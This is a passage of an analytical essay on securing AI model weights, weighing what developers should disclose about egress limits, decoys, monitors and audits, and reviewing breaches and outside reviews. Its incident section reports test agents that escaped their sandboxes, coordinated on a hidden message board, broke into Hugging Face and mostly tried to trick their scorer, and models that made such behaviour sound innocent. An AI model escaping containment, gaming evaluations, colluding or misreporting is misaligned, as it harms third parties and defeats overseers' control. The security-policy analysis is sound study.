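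Deciding whether to publish test results is harder. If approvers accepted 30% of fake requests in an exercise and the company published that figure, a thief would learn that an attempt was worth making, but customers and lawmakers would also learn that the control was weak. The company could retrain its approvers, repeat the exercise and then publish both results.

A thief who hits a cap notices straight away that the data has stopped flowing, but one whom a monitor silently flags may learn nothing. This is why *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) cites surveillance as a case where Swire thought secrecy helps a great deal. A detection threshold can stay secret through many attacks, so publishing it gives away more than publishing a cap.

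Inference verification is a partial exception. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much data a thief could hide while staying within the threshold, so a thief who knows the threshold can hide that much but no more. Keeping the seeds secret matters more than keeping the threshold secret. Most systems that look for unusual behaviour have no such limit, and a thief who knew what counted as unusual could avoid it.

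Knowing a control's settings is especially useful to an attacker when they vary across a system. For example, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's agent monitoring samples a far larger share of common coding agents' consequential actions than of other internal requests. A single average rate would not have shown an attacker which route was safer, but it would also have hidden the weak spot from the public.

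Decoys work by deception, so a thief gains something just by knowing they exist. Suppose a storage system contains one real set of weights and nine fakes. A thief who can't tell them apart has a 90% chance of opening a fake first and setting off an alarm. A thief who has read Anthropic's 2024 plan to plant fake weights would probably be more careful, which makes the decoys less likely to catch anyone but also slows the theft. Publishing how the decoys are designed is riskier than revealing that they exist. For example, if the company described how staff use the real files, a thief could look for the same pattern in the access records. The list of fakes has to stay secret, because anyone who has it can avoid them all.

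The case for secrecy is clearest for a list of exceptions. Shannon pointed out that a cipher with only one possible key offers no secrecy against anyone who knows the system, and a list of unprotected machines likewise has no key that stays secret once the list is disclosed. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 servers are exempt from its egress limits, and a thief runs a 1% risk of discovery with each server tried. Without the list, the thief has roughly even odds of finding an exempt server before being caught. With the list, the thief needs only one attempt and has a 99% chance of avoiding discovery.

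The number and age of the exceptions would be far less useful to a thief. A company could say that it has ten exceptions, that none is more than 90 days old and that a senior manager approved each one, without saying where they are. Outsiders would learn more from this than from the names of ten controls.

### The case for secrecy

Only a few developers have weights that justify a state's best efforts to steal them, and each runs a different network. Hackers can't practise on a copy of the network they plan to attack, and they learn only a little about one company's network by breaking into another's. Swire expected secrecy to work in these conditions.

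However, attempts are frequent and getting easier. RAND estimated that each leading cyber power could run more than a hundred serious operations a year. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) considers AI models very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and thinks attackers currently have the advantage. An attacker with a large team of AI agents can try more routes and record what each attempt revealed. Hiding a network's layout still delays attackers, but the delay will probably shrink each year.

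States can also combine details that look harmless on their own. A job advertisement might name a security product, a conference talk might mention a recent change, and a public roadmap shows which improvements the company hasn't finished. But a state doesn't have to rely on publications, since it can recruit an employee or a supplier. Withholding details from the public may therefore hinder criminal gangs more than intelligence services, which developers usually cite as their reason for withholding them.

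Secrecy looks more attractive when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Anderson describes an extreme case of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who worked for a million hours would have about a 0.1% chance of having found that same flaw. Outside testers would hardly help in this case, and any hint that narrowed the attacker's search would do harm.

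Because the theft of weights can't be undone, false confidence in the controls also does more harm. A developer that wrongly believes its controls work may train more dangerous models and copy them to more sites. If it publishes nothing about them, outsiders have no chance to point out the mistake before a thief exploits it.

Security gaps can stay open long after someone finds them. Anthropic has set itself a July 2027 deadline for completing a strong majority of the key security improvements on its list. A thief with that list could target the weakest points now. Anderson's equivalence argument depends on immediate repairs, but he notes that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software only the eighth time customers reported them.

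This justifies a delay but not permanent silence. Security researchers often give a vendor a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it, and Anderson argues that little may get done without the threat of publication. Even that threat may not be enough, and he recalls one vendor that spent the whole period arguing internally about which department was to blame.

Anthropic's newer reason for secrecy is to keep weaknesses out of models' training data. The older literature has no counterpart to this because it is about protecting documents, which can't use what they contain to plan an escape, as a model might. But secrecy may not keep the weaknesses from a model that works as an agent inside the company, since it may be able to read the relevant code directly. The company can also leave its security documents out of its own training data, although it can't make other developers do the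 same.

### The case for openness

A developer whose weights are stolen loses sales, but most of the victims of an attack using the stolen model would be other people. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore treat incentives as equal in importance to technical design. In passages reprinted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), they argue that systems are particularly prone to failure when the person guarding them doesn't bear the full cost of a failure.

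Lawmakers, customers and investors can influence how much a developer spends on security, and they need to know roughly how strong its defences are to judge whether it spends enough. This is true even though the developer already has hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and the public can't repair its servers.

Anderson and Moore also say that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers get little reward for improving it. If one AI company reached SL4 at great expense and another wrote a convincing web page about its "layered defences", most customers wouldn't know the difference. More description might not help them much, since they would still have to take the company's word for it. Test results are more useful to them than longer explanations, provided they know who did the testing and how hard the testers tried. Anderson and Moore note that some evaluation schemes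 are so badly run that approved products are less secure than random ones.

Publishing also lets developers learn from each other, which Anthropic gives as one of the aims of its roadmap. The largest developers could share what they learn privately, which would help thieves less. But this might leave out start-ups and universities with dangerous models, as well as the smaller data centre companies that increasingly hold copies of the weights.

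Publicity can also force a company to deal with problems it would otherwise ignore. Anderson's research group repeatedly found that makers of security products kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only under pressure, such as television coverage. Anthropic has noticed a milder version of this effect and says publishing its goals helps it coordinate the work across departments.

However, requiring companies to publish too much could leave them knowing less about their own defences, because employees may stop writing frank lists of weaknesses if they expect those lists to become public. A rule that required companies to publish aggregate results immediately and the details after repairs would reduce this risk, though probably not remove it.

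Strong security can deter attacks if potential thieves know about it. A gang that has good reason to believe a theft would take a year may not try. Deterrence works only if the claim is believable, so companies with weak security gain nothing from it. If several companies with strong security published convincing test results, thieves might reasonably conclude that those that published nothing had worse results.

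Deterrence can also shift an attack to another target instead of preventing it, as when Zhipu turned from Claude Fable to models whose safeguards it thought weaker. That helps the first developer but may not help the public. Publishing a control is most useful if it also pushes companies with weaker safeguards to improve.

### Commercial reasons for silence

A company may also withhold information to protect its advantage over its rivals. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a summary of a 2006 paper by Swire, separates this competitive motive from the security one. Openness can be good for business too, though, for example when a public standard attracts customers.

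Companies have an incentive to present commercial secrets as security secrets. Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US government required the company to share technical information with competitors unless disclosure might harm security. Anderson wrote that Microsoft was then describing many more parts of its systems as relevant to security than anyone had thought were. SB 53 creates less of this incentive because it accepts trade secrets as a separate reason for redaction, but a company may still cite security because it sounds better.

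Fear of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. Microsoft managers once argued that publishing source code would attract claims from people with weak patents. SB 53's penalties for breaking a published framework give AI developers a similar reason to say little.

Embarrassment is probably a common reason for secrecy, but it is harder to prove. In 2003, Citibank got a court order to stop Anderson and two colleagues from reporting flaws in cash-machine systems that were about to come up at a trial. They had published their attacks just before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times. The bank's customers had an obvious interest in knowing about the flaws, but the bank could argue that thieves had an interest in knowing about them too.

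Outsiders can't read a company's mind, but some behaviour fits one motive better than the other.

| Situation | What a security motive would lead to | What a commercial motive would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The company has fixed a weakness | Publication, at least in outline | Continued silence |
| Some test results are good and some are bad | Similar treatment of both | Publication of mostly good results |
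| Attackers can easily discover a detail themselves | No effort to hide it | Secrecy if rivals or customers would care |
| A regulator or reviewer promises confidentiality | Access to the full text | Reluctance, especially if the text could support a lawsuit |

None of these signs is conclusive. Describing a fixed weakness might reveal a similar one elsewhere, and a company might refuse access because it doubts that the reviewer can keep a secret.

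By these signs, Anthropic's record is mixed. It has let outside reviewers read withheld text and has published accounts of embarrassing incidents, but it has not published test results for its weight controls. The six caveats redacted from its August report could be a good test of why it withholds information. If the reason is security, Anthropic should be able to describe most of them once it has fixed the problems.

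### Apple's servers and the cryptography findings

Apple lets outsiders inspect much of Private Cloud Compute, the system it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It promised to publish every version of the server software it puts into service and to record each one in a public log that nobody can secretly alter. A phone won't send data to a server unless the server proves it is running software from the log. Researchers can also run the server software on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple has released the source code of some components and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

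Apple's approach is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended, since anyone can study the design and the security depends on secret keys inside the chips. It also fits Swire's conditions for openness, because very many people rely on the servers and few of them could check Apple's claims themselves. Apple also had a commercial reason to be open, because it sells privacy as a feature. Its decision therefore doesn't show that a company would accept the same openness if it reduced its sales.

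Private Cloud Compute protects customers' data, not model weights. Inspecting the software doesn't reveal which employees can enter the building or whether they would take a bribe. But an AI developer could copy part of the idea by publishing the software that enforces its egress limits or handles requests for weights. Outsiders could then attack a copy of that software set up to protect a worthless model. The developer would get some of the outside testing it needs, by Anderson's arithmetic, without exposing its real network.

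Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more in December 2026. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and didn't affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

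The name is the safest detail to publish about most controls on weights, but the name of a broken algorithm could be one of the most dangerous, because every well-equipped attacker would know where to aim their own AI models. Defenders could also use the name to decide which systems to replace first. The findings therefore belong in Swire's information-sharing category, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. The companies compromised by publishing the remedy but not the flaw.

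The compromise had drawbacks. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) reports that the lack of detail left room for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that a rushed upgrade will cost much more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

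The government's silence about the algorithms did not stop people from guessing, either. On 2 December the NSA published advice on which systems to upgrade. By 4 December, according to Soghoian, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the algorithms in that advice that the secret might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken one of those curves, P-256. Neither report settles what the companies found, but they show how much a careful reader can infer from a remedy. Likewise, when Anthropic announces new goals for the physical security of its data centres, it gives a thief a hint about where to look.

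The companies' behaviour is some evidence that their motive was security. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, noting that they didn't affect any systems in use. Both sets of findings advertised the models' abilities, so commercial interest doesn't explain why Anthropic explained one and withheld the other, but whether anyone depended on the algorithms does. Omitting the discovery dates is harder to justify on security grounds, although the dates might indicate how much work the attacks took.

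Outside experts had also started to organise an alternative to either publishing everything or staying silent. Schneier (2026) reported in November, in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, that a new Cryptography Incident Review Group would examine any attacks on cryptography that AI systems discover. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers have since judged Anthropic's separately published work on the new standards interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

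People who use weak cryptography can protect themselves by upgrading, so keeping them uninformed harms them directly. But only the developer can close a gap in its egress limits, and until it does, a precise account of the gap would help thieves and hardly any defenders. Outsiders can protect themselves from the theft of weights only by pressing the developer to do better. To do that, they need to know how strong its controls are, but not exactly where the weaknesses lie.

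## What incidents and outside reviews show about the controls

Outsiders can learn things from public security failures that developers' own documents usually leave out. Known incidents so far include leaked weights, stolen documents and models that broke out of their test environments, but no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights.

### Known thefts and breaches

| Case | What someone took or reached | Weights taken? | How it came to light | How long that took |
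|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The complete models | Yes | Someone posted them online | About a week after Meta began sharing them |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of the company's technology | None reported | A newspaper investigation | More than a year |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Hundreds of files on chips and data centres | None reported | Google noticed a later upload | About 19 months |
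| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | None reported | Press reports | Unclear |
| OpenAI's test models, July 2026 | Credentials and some private data from another company | None reported | The victim announced a break-in | Nine days until OpenAI realised its models were responsible |

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta's control over the weights ended when they reached an approved researcher's computer, so nobody had to break into Meta to get them. In January 2024, a watermarked copy of a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

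In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at AI companies. Controls on weights would not have protected the messaging system. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Woollacott covered the press reports on the breach in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

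US prosecutors said that from May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from confidential files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and found the earlier ones when it searched his network history. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His method would not work for terabytes of model weights, but the case shows that records only help if someone reviews them. Google had records of the first uploads for more than a year and a half before anyone looked at them closely.

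*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Using a model this way doesn't copy its weights. The incident may be the same one as the case involving the contractors' key in Anthropic's August risk report.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to have internet access. They could reach one internal service, which fetched software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models used previously unknown flaws in that service to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks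 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

OpenAI's account mentions no theft of weights, and the models don't seem to have been trying to copy themselves. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what he and two METR researchers found in the records. About 1,200 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, had shared tips through a hidden message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most often they joined to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer.

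OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, security staff closed one route and rebuilt the package service, but they didn't know how important the message board was. The agents had found another way out by 8 July and were running code at Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company made the connection a day later.

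In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true but gave a more flattering picture than the August report, which was the first to make clear that the alarm came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Two kinds of control failed in this case, at least as OpenAI had set them up for its tests. OpenAI restricted outgoing connections to one approved service, but the agents made that service forward their requests to other addresses. OpenAI also already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

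It is hard to tell how close the agents came to any weights. Between 13 and 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company says the cluster supported its virtual machines, and doesn't say it kept models there. Servers that hold weights may also have much stronger protection than a test sandbox. But OpenAI isolated the main model's weights afterwards and promised tighter control over access to weights in general, so it evidently saw room for improvement.

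Other organisations then found cases of their own. Anthropic's three cases took place during tests run by outside groups, according to The Decoder. Meta said that a misconfigured sandbox had given its Spark model internet access, and that the model exploited flaws in a connected service. The UK AI Security Institute reported agents that exceeded their limits in tests. As The Decoder describes them, these cases involved access to other systems, not the theft of weights.

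### Thefts that nobody would hear about

People outside the victim's security team made most of these cases public. The person who leaked LLaMA released it publicly, reporters uncovered the forum breach, and Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. A state that stole weights for its own use would try to keep the theft from being exposed in any of these ways.

Suppose each theft of a closed model's weights had a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years. The chance that the public knew of none would be 59% if there had been five thefts and 35% if there had been ten. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that developers' controls work, though it isn't evidence that thefts have happened either.

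The chance of discovery also depends on what the thief does with the model. If a criminal gang sold access to a stolen copy, customers might recognise the model from its answers, but an intelligence service could use the model in secret.

Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Any monitoring in place at the time had not alerted the company to them. Ranking developers by their number of known incidents is therefore risky, because a company that searches its records carefully and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches.

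Reporting rules also leave gaps. California and New York don't require developers to report a theft that has hurt nobody. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to another gap in Europe, where the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market. The main model in the OpenAI case was an internal one that the company never planned to release. This gap matters because a developer's newest unreleased model may be the one that a state most wants to steal.

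### The December 2026 ratings

Known incidents reveal little about the defences, so outsiders have tried to judge them directly. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a US firm that advises federal agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. The Washington Times (2024) report on its findings described some leading companies' protection against espionage as "pitiful". Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states.

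The Financial Times published a slightly lower estimate on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The ratings don't cover Google, Meta or xAI.

Two former US officials supported the general conclusion on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security didn't match their warnings about risk. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her saying they "should frankly be required to do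 a lot more".

Rosen told the newspaper that improving security would involve cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow model development. She also wanted the US government to give companies specialist help and classified assessments of the threats they face. RAND's interviewees and the SL5 draft reached similar conclusions about the need for government help.

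Many news outlets repeated the story, including ynet in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), but their reports add little independent support because they concern the same assessments. Reuters said it could not verify the Financial Times report. The evidence for the exact rating is therefore mainly two anonymous people's description of reviews that the public can't read, plus Rosen's own judgement.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious objection to a precise rating, because an outside assessor can't see how often approvers turn down requests for the weights or how low the egress limits are. But missing information can make a rating too high as well as too low. The assessor also wouldn't know about the six caveats that Anthropic removed from its August risk report, or about any unprotected server that the company had overlooked.

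The objection also doesn't change the main point. Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the strongest attackers, so the company and its critics agree that it hasn't reached level 4 or 5.

Anthropic's own standard gives some support to the words "just below", because it leaves out some of the insiders whom RAND's level 3 covers. A company could meet every other part of level 3 and still fall short because of this gap. Two-party control may stop most of these insiders in practice, and an assessor with access could test this by asking a few employees to try to steal the weights.

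### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic promised to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard, though it never promised to reach a particular RAND level. In November 2025, critics argued that it had failed to meet the standard at the cloud companies that run its models.

Their argument goes like this:

1. The standard promises strong protection against corporate spies.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold copies of Claude's weights in their data centres, and they compete with Anthropic.
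3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's spies could spend a long time with the machines, because their employer controls the doors, cameras and access logs.
4. A skilled team could then read the weights from memory, since the usual protections for cloud servers aren't designed to withstand unlimited physical access.

The critics didn't think such a theft was likely. The critic who set out the argument in most detail guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile in the following year. A company caught doing this could face criminal charges and lose far more than it gained. But Anthropic's standard listed the kinds of attacker it was meant to stop, and it didn't exempt those with a strong reason not to steal the weights.

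Anthropic's staff gave more than one answer. A senior member of the security team said that the ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. A colleague replied that the threat had been out of scope since May 2025, when Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders. On this reading, "insiders" could include people who work for a partner company.

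The colleague later said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He thought the standard covered partners' staff who could reach only the machines, and he had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had checked its partners.

Much of the confusion comes from the words "systems that process model weights" in the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider. A technician who repairs a server could meet that definition without permission to open any files on it. The critics had assumed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, but estimated that this broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Anthropic's employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, but that is a different group from the people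 the broad reading covers.

On the broad reading, Anthropic didn't break its promise to stop corporate spies, but the promise leaves out people at the three companies best placed to spy on it. On the narrow reading, the promise covers those people too, and whether Anthropic kept it depends on how well the cloud companies' machines are secured against the companies themselves.

Amazon says its Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers, gives its own staff no way to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the system's design that would undermine that claim. This is more reassuring about a dishonest administrator at a keyboard than about the attack the critics had in mind, in which a team opens the machine and attaches its own equipment.

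Another critic questioned how the standard can promise strong protection against criminals if it excludes every employee who can request access to weights, since criminals often get into a company by hijacking an employee's account. The answer depends on how well two-party control works.

A few facts would settle most of the dispute:

- how many people at Anthropic and at each partner fall under the exclusion
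- whether the machines that run Claude at each site use confidential computing
- whether Anthropic can check for itself who entered a server room and what they did there
- what happened when testers with a partner's level of physical access tried to take the weights, if anyone has tried this.

None of these facts is public. Publishing the last one before fixing any weakness could help a thief, but a clearer definition of "insider" and an approximate number of people would be fairly safe to release. An outsider can't tell from the public evidence whether Anthropic met its standard. It is fair to blame the company for the wording, which its own staff found hard to explain.

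### Audits and break-in tests

An outside auditor can check a company's security without publishing the details. For example, Amazon hired NCC Group to examine particular claims about the design of its Nitro system. Readers who trust the auditor can use its conclusions without seeing the full design. But an auditor that depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient, and the company can leave its weakest systems out of the review. A design review also can't show whether every machine follows the design.

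In a break-in test, people try to defeat the controls instead of checking that they exist. The company usually hires the testers itself and decides what they may attack and for how long. A real thief might start with a target that the company put off limits, such as the home of an employee who approves access to weights.

A test in which nobody breaks in is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company has a serious hole in its defences, and that testers would find such a hole half the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a hole falls only to about 67%. Several different, capable teams would have to try and fail before the company looked safe, and developers have published very few such results for the controls on weights.

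A successful break-in is more informative. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Three people with an AI model are well within the range of attackers a level 3 company should expect. But RAND's scale concerns the theft of weights, and attackers can get into part of a company without reaching them.

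### Reviewers who publish a verdict

A reviewer can also read confidential material and publish only an opinion of it. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the OpenAI incident is an example. According to their statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They reported that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had not redacted any information important to their conclusions.

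The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, but the company covered the cost of using its models to analyse the records, which the reviewers estimated at about $400,000 at normal prices. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out a small part of the attack. They found that the models analysing the records sometimes made the agents' behaviour sound more innocent than it was. They couldn't question the main model.

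The larger limit was the scope OpenAI had agreed to. The review covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt explains that it didn't cover the extent of the security breach, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. The agents gained administrator access to the research cluster after that week, so the review can't show whether they could have reached any weights from there. OpenAI also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the breach, but readers know about that work mainly from OpenAI.

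Reviewers of Anthropic's documents have had wider access to text, but they have mostly looked at other dangers. METR has published reviews of the company's claims about sabotage and automated research, and of its August claims about misalignment. A similar review of the appendix on weight security would be useful, because the reviewer could see which six controls have caveats and say whether any of the caveats is serious. The reviewer would need to know a good deal about computer security as well as how AI models behave.

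### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or longer and can test its systems instead of relying on documents. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, found several new weaknesses, and concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report (METR, 2026).

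An evaluator in this position could find out things an audit would miss, such as how many approvers accept a fake request for the weights. They could also return a few months later to check whether the company had fixed the problems they found. The public would need only the result and a description of how hard the evaluator had tried.

Combining evidence from several companies can also make it harder to tell which one has a particular weakness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined information from participating companies with its own tests and an embedded exercise. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The combined result doesn't show how well any one company is defended, so customers can't use it to choose the safest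 one.

Embedding evaluators also creates risks. An evaluator with enough access to test the controls on weights is one more person a spy could bribe or hack, so the company has to vet them and limit what they can do alone. An evaluator who spends months with a security team may also become reluctant to embarrass it. Rotating evaluators would make this less likely but give more people access.

The most basic problem with outside reviews is that developers can refuse them. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments, but it still needs an invitation, and a company that dislikes a verdict can offer less access next time. Critics of the OpenAI review wanted something closer to an air-accident investigation, where investigators decide what to examine and don't need the airline's consent. According to The Decoder, METR has itself called for companies to record incidents systematically and let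 independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. For weight security, outside reviewers would need to choose which copies of the weights to examine.
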